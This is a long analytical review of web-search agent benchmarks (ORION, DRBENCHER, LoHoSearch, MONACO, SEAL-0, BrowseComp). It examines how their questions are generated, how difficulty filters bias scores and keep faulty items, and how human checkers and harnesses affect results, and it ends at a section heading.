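The question still has to make its assumptions clear, including the temperature. With standard constants and an elevation of 3,776 metres, the formula gives about 65 kilopascals at 15°C and about 63 at 0°C, a gap slightly larger than the 2% error that Lee and colleagues allow when marking.

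Next, the generator collects chains of facts about the entity from Wikidata. A chain can run through an intermediate entity: for example, a mountain pass lies in one range, and that range borders another. A language model takes one distinctive fact from each chain, and the generator checks that fact against the chain and Wikipedia. At least three facts must pass.

The language model then uses these facts to describe the entity without naming it, and adds the calculation. The generator reruns the calculation and discards questions that contain the entity's name or the answer, or that it classifies as ambiguous. Another program removes questions too similar to others in the set. Because the process is automatic, test makers can generate new questions if the old ones leak.

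Lee and colleagues rate each question with a Compositional Complexity Index:

CCI = E + P

E is the number of entities the agent must identify, and P is the number of distinct properties it must look up for each one. One question describes the city of Los Ángeles in Chile and asks for its population density. The agent must identify the city and look up two properties, population and area, so the index is 1 + 2 = 3. A question about how a pendulum clock would drift on the Zugspitze requires only the mountain's elevation, so its index is 1 + 1 = 2.

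Unlike a count of operations, the index ignores how complicated the formula is, so a long formula with one unknown figure scores no higher than a short one. This seems reasonable for agents that can run code, but the index also misses other kinds of work. Comparing the elevations of two mountains takes two lookups but counts as one property, and an unclear description of a city scores the same as an obvious one.

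Some evidence suggests that the index tracks difficulty. Across six models, average accuracy was 18.8% on questions with an index of 2, 11.1% on those with an index of 3, and 7.4% on those with 4 or more. But the correlation between the index and accuracy was weak (−0.22), and the subject area often mattered more. Among questions with an index of 2, the models got 37.5% right in history and only 6.0% in finance. The published settings list no search tool for these tests, so the figures may mainly measure how well models remember the necessary facts.

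Human reviewers rejected 86 of the 354 generated questions, even though the answers were calculated first. In 30 cases the underlying data was wrong or out of date, and in 24 the description was ambiguous or fitted more than one entity. The language model also introduced mistakes when it turned facts into prose. In Wikidata, Nufenen Pass is in the Lepontine Alps, which border the Uri Alps, but the model wrote in one question that the pass itself borders the Uri Alps.

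DRBENCHER can reproduce a calculation exactly, but unlike LoHoSearch, it doesn't compare the full sets of entities that fit its clues. If a description fits two cities, a correct formula can't settle which one is meant. LoHoSearch tests its clues more thoroughly but includes no calculations of this kind.

### Questions written without templates

A template may produce a question that is clear and has a single answer but that nobody would ask, such as what the square root of a magazine honouree's age is. For *MONACO* (2026), Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues instead asked people to write questions that would interest a particular kind of person, such as a history professor or an amateur chef.

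The 24 writers worked without templates. Each saw five deliberately time-consuming sample questions and was paid $0.90 per question. They wrote 1,851 questions. Other workers then broke these into steps, found the answers in Wikipedia and checked them, which left 1,315 questions.

One MONACO question asks which traditional Bulgarian dishes would suit a girlfriend who is allergic to eggs and dairy. Another asks whether left-wing parties in Europe are more likely than right-wing ones to have women as leaders. The second question is short and easy to understand, but its recorded evidence comes from 719 Wikipedia pages. MONACO's questions draw on 43 pages on average, with a median of 12.

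These questions are difficult mainly because they require so much information, even when the subject is well known. One question is which Nobel Prize category has had the fewest recipients born in Asia. To answer it, an agent has to find out where hundreds of laureates were born and count them by category. The counting is simple, but the agent can't skip it the way it can skip the square root in ORION's *Time* question.

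Wolfson and colleagues tested how natural their MONACO questions seemed by mixing them with questions from eight older benchmarks. Eighteen graduate students judged whether an expert, an ordinary user or a rule-based computer program had most likely written each one. They attributed 20% of the MONACO questions to a program and 49% to an expert. For Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, the figures were 7% and 13%.

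The students also rated how likely it was that the person asking already knew the answer. This is a useful test of realism because people normally ask questions to learn something. On both measures, MONACO was closer to the benchmarks that Wolfson and colleagues classed as natural than to those made partly by machine. The study didn't include ORION, LoHoSearch or DRBENCHER. Given the examples above, many of their questions would probably score poorly, but nobody has measured this in the same way.

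Writing without templates also produced more varied questions. Wolfson and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each benchmark and recorded the sequence of operations needed to answer each one. They found 119 different sequences in MONACO and no more than 40 in any other benchmark. Part of the gap may arise because people broke the MONACO questions into steps, while GPT-4o did this for the rest. But the gap is large, and a fixed set of templates would likely produce less variety.

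Questions written by people can still be unrealistic. Wolfson and colleagues point out that BrowseComp's hand-written questions read like trivia from someone who already knows the answer. The people who wrote questions for their own benchmark, MONACO, were also imagining what others might want to know, so it isn't a record of real requests.

Natural questions can also be harder to mark. Another MONACO question asks for museums that hold the most famous paintings by the leading French Impressionists, and people may disagree about which paintings and painters qualify. Wolfson and colleagues expect the answers to about half of their questions to change over time, 16% of them every year. A test maker using a template can choose facts that are fixed and easy to check.

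Artificial questions can still be useful for testing a particular skill. An agent that solves a LoHoSearch question has probably kept track of many candidates, an ability that may also help with ordinary research. But users seldom provide clues that lead to exactly one answer. They are more likely to leave terms undefined, so a helpful agent may need to ask what they mean or explain its assumptions. An agent that answered the Heaton question with both 97 and 86, and explained the difference, would serve a user well, but a benchmark with one gold answer has no good way to reward that response.

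## How questions are filtered to defeat current systems

A question can take several steps and still be easy for an agent, so test makers often try draft questions on existing AI systems and remove or rewrite the ones those systems answer correctly. This step, called a difficulty filter, makes a benchmark harder, but it can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to how well an agent searches.

### Filters in ORION, DRBENCHER and LoHoSearch

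For ORION, Huang and colleagues kept the draft questions that challenged AI assistants. Annotators made the easy ones harder by using rarer entities or extra operations, more than once if necessary. Huang and colleagues mention only ChatGPT by name for this step, and they don't report how many attempts it had, whether it could search the web or how many questions needed rewriting.

Repeated rewriting can make an easy question look hard by chance. Suppose an assistant solves a question 80% of the time, and annotators add conditions that make no real difference, like the square root in ORION's *Time* question. If they test three versions once each, the assistant has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of failing at least one. The annotators may then keep a failed version as a hard question.

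Lee and colleagues describe DRBENCHER's filter in much more detail. They used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, which also wrote the questions. The model first answered each question ten times from memory, and they dropped any question it got right at least five times. It then had ten more attempts with a browser, specialist data tools and a Python interpreter, and the same limit applied. A surviving question could therefore be one the model answers correctly four times in ten. The filter accepted answers within 5% of the gold answer, compared with 2% in the final scoring, so some answers that would be marked wrong in the final scoring still counted towards dropping a question.

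For LoHoSearch, Zhao and colleagues first had several search agents of different abilities attempt each question, and removed any question for which an agent found a valid alternative answer. They then had an agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt each remaining question several times, and removed those it repeatedly solved. They don't say how many attempts it made. Checking for alternative answers first is important because a difficulty filter would tend to keep ambiguous questions.

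### SEAL-0, a test that began at zero

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stricter filter. Web searches for its questions return conflicting, misleading or unhelpful results. Researchers in language technology wrote the questions, spending an average of more than an hour on each, and revised them until several models failed repeatedly. At least two graduate-level reviewers and then an expert checked every question.

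The core set, SEAL-0, has 111 questions. To select them, Pham and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the "mini" versions of both, and Llama 4 Scout, all with and without browsing. They kept a question only if every model failed across 10 to 15 attempts. It isn't clear whether this means 10 to 15 attempts per model or in total, which could be as few as one attempt per model in each mode. The difference matters because a model with a 20% chance of solving a question will fail a single attempt 80% of the time, but ten in a row only 11% of the time.

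All five models scored 0% on the finished set because of the selection rule, so the score is a poor measure of their ability. GPT-4.1 scored 20.5% with search on SEAL-Hard, a set of 254 questions made up of SEAL-0 and other difficult questions that did not meet the strict standard. That works out to about 36% on the 143 questions outside SEAL-0.

Scores from models that were not used in the filtering better indicate SEAL-0's difficulty. With search, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 4.5% and its stronger o3 scored 14.4%. Pham and colleagues tested GPT-5 after releasing the questions, and it scored 43.2%. They caution that the questions may have been in its training data or that it may have found the dataset online.

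People also found SEAL-Hard difficult. Five researchers who hadn't written the questions attempted 50 of them, with unlimited use of Google but only 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8% and the best scored 64%, while o3 scored 28%. Even when they received five pages, one of which contained the correct answer, their average rose only to 50.4%. The questions may be hard to reason about even with the evidence available, or some of the reference answers may be disputable.

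Scores on SEAL-0 have since risen sharply. *ROMA* (2026) reports 45.9% for a system that splits a question into smaller tasks and combines the results. Its underlying model, GLM-4.6, scored 14.5% with ordinary search, so new software around the same model roughly tripled the score. *Argus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, May 2026) reports 56.2% for a system that sends out several searchers and keeps a shared record of the evidence they find.

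*Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026) reports the highest score, 65.8%, for an agent with 27 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model, scored 61.3% with the same software. To limit cheating, the team blocked the website that hosts the dataset and any page that mentioned the benchmark by name. Their agent could also check its work and try again. Without that option it scored 62.2%, only one more correct answer than DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

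Accuracy on SEAL-0 rose from 0% to about 66% in a year and a half. The models that Pham and colleagues chose in early 2025 failed its questions, but the next generation of models could answer many of them.

### How selection lowers a score

Filtering can lower an agent's score even when the agent stays the same. Suppose a test maker has 1,000 draft questions, and an agent solves half of them 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Its expected accuracy is 50%. The test maker runs the agent once and keeps only the questions it fails, about 100 from the easier half and 400 from the harder half. If the same agent then attempts those 500 questions again, its expected accuracy is 32%.

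| | Easier questions | Harder questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Kept after one failure | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Expected correct answers on a fresh attempt | 80 | 80 | 160 |

On a fresh attempt, the agent should get 160 of the 500 remaining questions right. Its expected accuracy has fallen from 50% to 32% because most of the remaining questions are harder ones. This is fine if the aim is a harder test, but the 32% doesn't measure the agent's accuracy on the drafts.

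The agent scored 0% on those 500 questions during filtering, so its score appears to jump from 0% to 32% even though the agent has not improved. This is regression to the mean, which happens here because some of the failures were bad luck that tends not to repeat. When a later version of a filter model does better on a benchmark, part of the gain may have the same cause.

More attempts make the filter less dependent on luck. With ten attempts and DRBENCHER's limit of half correct, the test maker would keep about 484 of the harder questions and only three of the easier ones. The agent's expected accuracy on a fresh attempt would then be even lower, about 20%, but almost all of the remaining questions really would be hard for it.

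Without scores on ORION's original draft questions, readers cannot tell how much of the low accuracy on the finished benchmark comes from how the questions were selected. An assistant could have answered most of the drafts correctly and still fail most of the questions that were kept.

### Why faulty questions survive

A filter that keeps only the questions a model fails also tends to keep questions with wrong gold answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong gold answers. The model solves 70% of the 900 sound questions and fails the other 270. It is also marked wrong on all 100 faulty questions, assuming it never gives the same wrong answer as the test maker. The filter keeps 370 questions, and the faulty share rises from 10% to 27%. A perfect agent would score only 73% on this benchmark.

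If f is the faulty share of the candidates and a is the model's accuracy on the sound ones, the faulty share after filtering is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − a))

The share of faulty questions grows as the model used for filtering improves. If the model solves 90% of the sound questions, the filter keeps only 90 of them alongside the 100 faulty ones, so more than half of the benchmark is faulty. Test makers still need strong models to find hard questions.

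*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It applied various filters to 50,000 images whose labels other researchers had twice rechecked, then counted the wrong labels among the images that survived. Wrong labels were more common among the surviving images, and the increase followed a predictable curve. The same curve predicted, to within 1.6 percentage points, the share of disputed answers among questions that vision-language models failed.

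The problem affects some published benchmarks more than others. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. In ImageNet-A, another set of images that models had failed, the figure was 10%, no higher than the 11.1% in ImageNet itself, so filtering does not always raise the error rate. *Hard or Mislabeled?* recommends that test makers try their filter on a set with corrected labels and report the error rate among the items it keeps.

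Human reviewers can catch flawed questions that pass the filter. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, four models attempted 2,200 candidate questions, and reviewers then checked the 1,013 that at most two models had answered correctly. All four models had failed 147 of these, and the paper warns that such questions may be difficult, ambiguous or invalid.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues used agents to tell these cases apart when they wrote training questions for Bathys. One agent attempted each question repeatedly to estimate its difficulty, while another searched for competing answers and then examined the evidence for the recorded answer. If a question failed either check, the team's software tried to repair it, for example by restoring a missing fact, and discarded it if repeated repairs didn't work. This safeguard is sensible, but an agent can miss a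 competing answer just as a person can.

### Bias against the filter model

A filter may also be unfair to the models used for filtering. Suppose a test maker drops every question that at least three of five models answer correctly. When exactly two of the other four models solve a question, the fifth model's answer decides whether the question stays. It is dropped if that model succeeds, so the model loses credit for the correct answer. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) proves that this effect always works in the same direction and examines how far the penalty extends to related models that took no part in the filtering.

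In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language tests using 18 models in turn. They trained many simple classifiers on each model's internal representations of the test examples, removed the examples that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process. Scores fell for nearly all models, and fell especially far when the model being tested shared its original training with the model used for filtering.

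The rankings also changed with the choice of filter. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. The scores were so close together that a few answers could change a model's rank, so some of the changes in ranking were probably due to chance. Phang and colleagues also found that the filter tended to keep examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so the rankings depended heavily on the most contentious labels.

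Lee and colleagues tested DRBENCHER for this kind of bias by repeating the filter with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick while leaving question generation unchanged. The original filter, which used gpt-oss-120b, kept 113 questions, and the Llama filter kept 193. The two sets shared 89 questions, or 78.8% of the original 113. The table below rearranges these figures, counting a question as solved if the model reached the limit of half correct at either stage.

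| | Llama 4 Maverick did not solve | Llama 4 Maverick solved |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b did not solve | 89 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-120b solved | 104 | Not reported |

The overlap shows that most questions the original filter kept are hard for more than one company's model. But Llama was the weaker model, and a weaker model fails more questions of every kind. If it had failed every candidate, the overlap would have been 100%. Lee and colleagues also point out that the gold answers to all 89 shared questions matched, as expected, because the pipeline had calculated the answers before either filter ran.

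A filter can also reverse the ranking of two models. If both filters started from the same candidates, gpt-oss-120b solved 104 questions that Llama didn't, and Llama solved only 24 that gpt-oss-120b didn't. The original filter removed the 104 and kept the 24, so Llama would look like the better model on the remaining questions.

Lee and colleagues describe the filter model as a setting that controls the benchmark's difficulty, but their comparison doesn't rule out a bias against OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 scored 10.6% on the finished benchmark and Llama 4 Maverick scored 17.9%, even though GPT-5.2 identified the unnamed entities more often. Such a bias could explain this, but so could differences in which figures the models remembered. A better test would be to filter the questions separately with models from several companies, then score every model on each resulting set.

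The same concern applies to ORION. ChatGPT helped select its questions, so comparisons on it between OpenAI's products and those of other companies may be slightly unfair to OpenAI. The disadvantage need not be large, since DeepSeek-V3.2 filtered LoHoSearch's questions and a later DeepSeek model still came second among the systems tested.

### The case for filtering

Without a filter, a benchmark can quickly become so easy that it no longer separates strong systems. Phang and colleagues noted in 2021 that models had already passed the human baselines on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tests. If every leading agent scores close to 100%, the differences between them are small and may come mostly from faulty questions.

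Suppose two agents solve the same 900 of 1,000 questions, and one solves 60 of the remaining 100 while the other solves 40. Their overall scores are 96% and 94%. If the test maker removes the 900 questions both agents solve, the scores become 60% and 40%. The gap is still 20 questions, so filtering has added no evidence about which agent is better, but the test now costs about a tenth as much to run.

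Using fewer questions matters because a web-search agent may need dozens of searches and page visits to answer each one, and a person may need an hour to write or check it. If the test maker had to limit the test to 100 questions and chose them at random from the original 1,000, only about ten would separate the agents. The expected gap between the agents' scores would be two questions, which could easily disappear by chance.

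There is also evidence that filtering can preserve rankings. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, checked this with seven models. It excluded each model in turn, removed only the questions that the other six all answered correctly, and tested the excluded model on the rest. Scores were 8 to 16 percentage points lower than on the full set, but the models ranked in the same order. A further model scored 72% on all 2,665 questions and 59% on the 1,696 in the published version, a drop within the range expected from the experiment.

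This filter was much milder than SEAL-0's, and the questions tested knowledge rather than web search. A question that every model solves can't help rank those models, so little is lost by removing it. SEAL-0 removed every question that any of its five models had solved, including those that would have shown which of the five was best. All five therefore scored zero, and the benchmark can't rank them, although it can still separate newer systems that weren't used in the selection.

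## How people check the answers and their sources

A difficulty filter tends to keep questions with wrong gold answers, so test makers rely on people to find these errors. They usually want each gold answer to be source-grounded, meaning that the benchmark records the answer with the web pages that support each step towards it. How well this checking protects a benchmark depends on what the checkers look for and how much time they spend.

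### What a checker has to establish

Suppose a checker receives the earlier question about the age of the French department of Jura at the Battle of Sedan, with 80 years as the recorded answer. The checker has to establish five things:

- **A source supports each step.** One page should date the department to 1790, and another should date the battle to 1870.
- **The answer follows from the facts.** Here it does, since 1870 − 1790 = 80.
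- **The wording has one reading.** This question fails, because the 1940 battle at Sedan gives a different answer, 150 years.
- **No other answer fits.** This matters most when a question asks for a name.
- **The facts have not changed.** These dates are fixed, but the department's population would not be.

Checkers usually find it hardest to establish that no other answer fits. Suppose the question instead asks which French department was 80 years old at the Battle of Sedan in 1870, and the recorded answer is Jura. The checker can confirm that answer with the same two dates. But France created 83 departments in 1790, so dozens of other answers are also correct. The checker will discover this only by looking at departments the question writer never mentioned.

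Confirming an answer takes roughly one lookup per clue. To rule out every other answer, a checker has to go through all the candidates that fit the narrowest clue. If 300 albums fit that clue and each takes two minutes to check, one question will take ten hours. The checker also needs a complete list of those albums, which may not exist for an obscure subject.

Checkers can also give the question to someone who hasn't seen the gold answer. If that person reaches a different answer, either someone has made a mistake or the question allows both answers. This is a stronger test than confirming the recorded answer, but it is slow for questions that take hours to solve.

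### ORION's annotators

According to Huang and colleagues, ORION's annotators labelled several sources of evidence for each question and recorded the whole chain of reasoning behind the answer. They counted a fact as credible only if they could verify it independently in more than one authoritative source, such as Wikipedia, an academic article or a government document. More than 95% of the links in the finished benchmark lead to such sources.

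Requiring several sources should catch isolated errors, such as a mistyped birth year. It helps less when the sources copy one another, and many websites copy Wikipedia. It also doesn't show whether a question is worded ambiguously. For example, an annotator could find several authoritative sources for both starting dates in the Heaton question, 1776 and 1787.

The 95% figure is a percentage of links, so the share of questions with at least one weaker source could be much higher than 5%. If a question has four links, and each has a 5% chance of leading to a less reliable site, there is about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) that at least one does. Even a link to a reliable site may not support the step it accompanies.

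The dataset card, *ORION Evaluation Results*, lists a verified answer, accepted variants and evidence links for each question. The paper describes a finished entry similarly. Neither description includes the written chain of reasoning, so readers outside the project may have to reconstruct it from the links, working out which link supports which step.

Huang and colleagues describe the fact-checking before the difficulty filter and don't mention a second check. This is another concern because rewriting a question during filtering can produce a new answer that needs new evidence, though the annotators may well have updated the sources as they went.

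It also doesn't report how many annotators took part, how often they agreed, how many drafts they rejected or how well people do on the finished questions. Human accuracy would be especially useful. If careful people who didn't know the gold answer to a question often agreed on a different one, the question would probably be at fault. Without these figures, readers can't tell how well the annotation rules worked.

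### DRBENCHER's human review

Lee and colleagues described their review of DRBENCHER in far more detail. They recruited seven annotators, each with more than five years' experience in work such as evaluating question-answering systems, and assigned two to each of the five subject areas. The annotators saw each question along with its gold answer, the recorded entity, the property lookups, the calculation code and the supporting Wikipedia articles. They judged whether the clues led to the recorded entity and whether the question was clear and accurate. They had to explain any rejection.

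Annotators can spot mistakes in the recorded reasoning fairly easily this way. They are probably less likely to find other entities that fit the clues, because they start from the recorded entity.

Of the 354 questions, 268 (75.7%) passed. The table below shows why the other 86 failed. Lee and colleagues don't give examples of ambiguous descriptions or wrong entities, so those two examples are invented.

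| Fault | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated data | 30 | A company's figure has changed since an earlier quarterly filing |
| Ambiguous description | 24 | "A port founded by the Romans that has hosted the Olympics" fits both London and Barcelona (invented) |
| False statement added by the language model | 19 | A question describes two unrelated capes as "twin headlands" |
| Wrong entity | 9 | The clues describe Austria's highest mountain, but the calculation uses Germany's (invented) |
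| Fact attached to the wrong entity in a chain | 4 | A question gives Nufenen Pass a border that belongs to its mountain range |

Lee and colleagues also report that 84.2% of the questions are valid if stale data is left out. To get this figure, they count the 30 questions with wrong or outdated data as valid. If those questions are removed from the total instead, 268 of the remaining 324 are valid, or 82.7%.

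The annotators often disagreed. The agreement figures cover 159 questions that two people judged, and the two gave the same verdict on 121 of them, or 76.1%. But if most questions are sound, two annotators who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed share of disagreements, and Dₑ is the share expected if the same verdicts were paired at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. DRBENCHER's alpha was 0.30.

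Alpha can be this low despite 76% agreement because much of that agreement could occur by chance. Suppose 22% of all verdicts were rejections, which is within the range of error rates that Lee and colleagues give. Random pairs of verdicts would then agree about 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²) and disagree about 34% of the time. The annotators disagreed 24% of the time, so alpha would be about 1 − 24/34, or 0.3.

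On the same assumption, the 159 pairs contain about 70 rejections. Each of the 38 disagreements includes one rejection, which leaves about 32, or 16 questions that both annotators rejected. At least one annotator therefore rejected about 54 questions, and a single annotator would probably have missed many of the faults.

Lee and colleagues cite a rule that labels with an alpha below 0.667 are too unreliable to use without further review. The paper's first author therefore compared every annotation with the original data and articles, made the final decisions, and recorded a reason for each.

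They argue that alpha is low because faults are uncommon and often hard to judge. The disagreements support this to some extent. Of the 38 disagreements, 25 involved possible false statements by the language model, 15 involved possible ambiguity, and some involved both. Only four were about outdated data. In biochemistry, where alpha was just 0.10, annotators disagreed, for example, about whether a compound was "naturally sourced" from a plant.

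Even so, the final verdicts depended heavily on one person, who had also helped create the benchmark. A second, independent adjudicator would have given a better idea of how many faults remain in the 268 approved questions.

### LoHoSearch's unconfirmed answers

Zhao and colleagues report a much lower rejection rate for LoHoSearch. Professional annotators accepted 75.5% of the questions as written and another 22.3% after small edits, such as correcting unnatural phrasing. They discarded the other 2.2% for serious problems such as logical inconsistencies.

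DRBENCHER's annotators rejected 24% of its drafts, about ten times LoHoSearch's rate, but the difference doesn't reflect draft quality alone. Zhao and colleagues had already used search agents to remove LoHoSearch questions with alternative answers, and their annotators could repair a question's wording, while DRBENCHER's could only accept or reject it.

A LoHoSearch question could also pass without proof that its answer was unique. Annotators confirmed uniqueness for only 70.8% of questions. If that percentage applies to the finished benchmark, about 159 of its 544 questions have answers that were not confirmed to be unique.

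Zhao and colleagues reasonably take this as further evidence that the questions are hard, but it also means that the benchmark is hard to check. Large search spaces and interlocking clues make the questions difficult for annotators as well as agents. If one in ten of the unconfirmed questions had a second valid answer, that would affect about 16 questions, or 3% of the benchmark.

### Audits of published benchmarks

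Researchers have also checked benchmarks after publication. BrowseComp's answers came without links to supporting pages, so Chen and colleagues had to find the evidence when they built BrowseComp-Plus from the same questions. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer, and asked it for a page and passage supporting every clue. They dropped 261 of the 1,266 questions at this stage because o3 supplied no usable evidence or because they couldn't download a page it cited.

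Fourteen university students then checked the remaining 1,005 questions and marked the text that supported each clue. If the evidence was incomplete, they had to search for at least 20 minutes before giving up. The 830 questions that passed were 83% of those the students checked and 66% of the original benchmark. When annotators cross-checked samples of one another's work, they agreed more than 80% of the time on average.

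The students most often rejected a question because they couldn't find enough evidence. A correct answer may rest on a page that is hard to find, so the rejections don't show that a third of BrowseComp's answers are wrong. But the checking took more than 400 hours, or about 24 minutes per question, and most of that time was spent confirming known answers. A thorough search for rival answers would have taken much longer.

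Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults, which make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks; the figure was 17.1% for the eight benchmarks on information retrieval. These faults include unclear instructions and unfair marking as well as wrong gold answers, so the share of tasks with wrong gold answers must be lower.

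The agent also made mistakes. Human reviewers checked 56 of its major findings from 12 prominent benchmarks, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%. The agent may have been more or less accurate on the other benchmarks.

Auditors can save time by starting with questions where several models agree on an answer that differs from the gold answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) tried this on cybersecurity benchmarks, flagging a question if at least half the models chose the same non-gold answer. An automated verifier then examined 998 flagged questions and judged the gold answer wrong in 238 and correct in 653. In the rest, it was uncertain or judged both answers wrong. Agreement among models is therefore a useful reason to recheck a question, but replacing the gold answers with the models' answers would have introduced more errors than it fixed.

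Some questions have valid answers that their original labels leave out. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) rechecked questions from HotpotQA and other benchmarks. It added valid answers that models gave but the labels had missed, and removed questions that were too open-ended to mark. This method can still miss valid answers that none of the models gave.

In other cases, people can't agree on the right label. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) covers benchmarks that test whether a model can judge if a claim is true. Models helped pick out suspicious examples, and the two annotators who reviewed them agreed on only 52.4%. The researchers corrected the clear errors and moved the ambiguous examples to a separate set. Test makers could also set aside ambiguous search questions, which may still be useful for testing whether an agent notices the ambiguity.

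An audit can check a sample of the answers. *VersionRAG* (2025), which deals with documents that have several versions, describes a check of 120 gold answers in which annotators labelled each one correct, wrong, ambiguous or unverifiable. If about 10% of ORION's answers were faulty, a random sample of 120 from its 310 questions would usually give an estimate within five percentage points of the true figure. Checking that sample at BrowseComp-Plus's pace would take about 48 hours of work.

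### Answers that go out of date

A gold answer can become outdated after an annotator approves it, especially in finance, where companies publish new figures every quarter. Of the 30 DRBENCHER questions with wrong or outdated data, 22 were about finance. Only 66.3% of the financial questions passed review, compared with 85.5% of the geographical ones.

Test makers can reduce the problem by putting a date in the question. ORION's question about tall buildings specifies 2024, and the one about UK heirs ends in 2025. But web pages still change, so an agent that reads a current list of tall buildings has to work out which ones were there in 2024.

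Lee and colleagues suggest rerunning DRBENCHER's calculations with current data to catch stale answers automatically. This would be harder for ORION because its answers don't all come from a database, so someone might have to reread the sources.

Another solution is to save the evidence. In BrowseComp-Plus, agents search a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, which includes an average of 6.1 supporting documents per question. The documents and gold answers therefore stay consistent even if the real-world facts change. However, the benchmark no longer tests whether an agent can find information on the live web.

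If an agent searches the live web, an outdated gold answer can reward poor research, because the agent may be marked correct for relying on an old page or on its training data.

### The highest score a perfect agent can reach

Faulty questions limit the score of even a perfect agent. Suppose a share w of the gold answers are wrong, and a further share u of the questions have two equally reasonable answers, only one of which the benchmark accepts. If a perfect agent chooses between those two at random, its expected score is

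1 − w − u/2

If 5% of a benchmark's listed answers are wrong and another 10% of its questions have two correct answers but list only one, a perfect agent would score 90% on average. Accepting both answers would raise this to 95%.

If Lee and colleagues had released all 354 DRBENCHER questions without human review, and agents could get no credit for the 86 faulty ones, the highest possible score would have been 75.7%. The highest possible score on ORION is unknown because Huang and colleagues don't report an error rate.

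The same reasoning can be used to correct an agent's score for faulty questions. If a share f of the questions are faulty and the agent never gets credit for them, an overall score of s means its accuracy on the sound questions is s / (1 − f). The table applies this formula to an agent that scores 30%.

| Faulty questions | Highest possible score | Agent's accuracy on sound questions |
|---|---|---|
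| 0% | 100% | 30% |
| 10% | 90% | 33% |
| 25% | 75% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

A fault rate of 25%, close to that of DRBENCHER's drafts, would therefore explain 25 of the 70 percentage points the agent lost. The other 45 would need another explanation, such as poor searching or harsh marking.

Wrong labels can distort scores much more after strict filtering. *Hard or Mislabeled?* tested 36 image models on photographs that other models had failed to identify. The 36 models scored 22%, and about half of their errors were on photographs with wrong labels. On the photographs with verified labels, they scored 44%, which is twice as high but still low.

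Faulty questions can also distort comparisons between agents. If no agent gets credit for them, the ranking stays the same but the gaps shrink. With 25% faulty questions, for example, a 20-point gap on the sound questions becomes a 15-point gap overall. But the ranking can change when an agent gains points by making the same mistake as the test maker, or when a fault affects some agents more than others. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks their auditing agent had flagged, average scores on two programming benchmarks rose by nearly 10%, and some models changed places in the rankings.

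## How the agent is run and its answers graded

Even when a benchmark's questions are perfect, its scores depend on the software around the language model and the judge that grades the answers, as well as on the model itself. Researchers call this software the harness, or scaffold. It includes the search engine, the page reader, the prompts, and the limits on searches and text.

### How ManuSearch works

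ManuSearch, the agent published with ORION, divides the work among a planner, a searcher and a reader, as in the earlier Torch Song example. The planner issues one sub-question at a time. The searcher turns it into up to three Google queries, each with a note on what information to find. The software takes the top five pages for each query, and the reader uses the note to extract the relevant text.

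The searcher can search again or answer the sub-question. If sources conflict, its instructions are to prefer Wikipedia, then government agencies, educational institutions and well-known research organizations. That rule may suit ORION especially well, because the benchmark's annotators also treated Wikipedia as authoritative.

If ManuSearch fails to produce an answer, it falls back on answering closed-book, without searching. This can't lower its score on a benchmark that gives no credit for a blank, but some of its correct answers may have come without any help from search. Huang and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

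The agent has two main versions. One uses QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, as both planner and searcher. The other uses DeepSeek-R1 to plan and DeepSeek-V3 to search. In both, the reader is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that answers without extended reasoning.

### Changing one part of ManuSearch

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to see how much that part matters. To reduce computation, Huang and colleagues ran their ablations on 100 randomly chosen FRAMES questions and a subset of GAIA.

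The first test compared reading every page the search returned with letting the model choose pages from their titles and summaries. With QwQ as planner and searcher, accuracy on FRAMES was 64% when the agent read everything and 56% when it chose. A model that chooses can skip a page it needs. But with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the searcher, accuracy was 63% when the agent read everything and 62% when it chose, and on GAIA that version did slightly better when it chose. The better method therefore seems to depend on the model that uses the results.

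Changing only the reader also changed the score. The QwQ version scored 64% on FRAMES with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the reader, 61% with QwQ and 59% with GPT-4o-mini. QwQ did worse than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct even though it is the stronger reasoner. Changing the planner and searcher had less effect, and all four combinations scored between 62% and 64%.

These samples are too small to settle differences of a few points. Even the eight-question gap between reading everything and choosing pages could be luck. If reading everything got 14 questions right that choosing pages got wrong, and the reverse happened on 6, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. The DeepSeek version scored 62% on the sample but 71.8% on all 824 FRAMES questions. It trailed the QwQ version on the sample but beat it on the full set.

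### The same model in two harnesses

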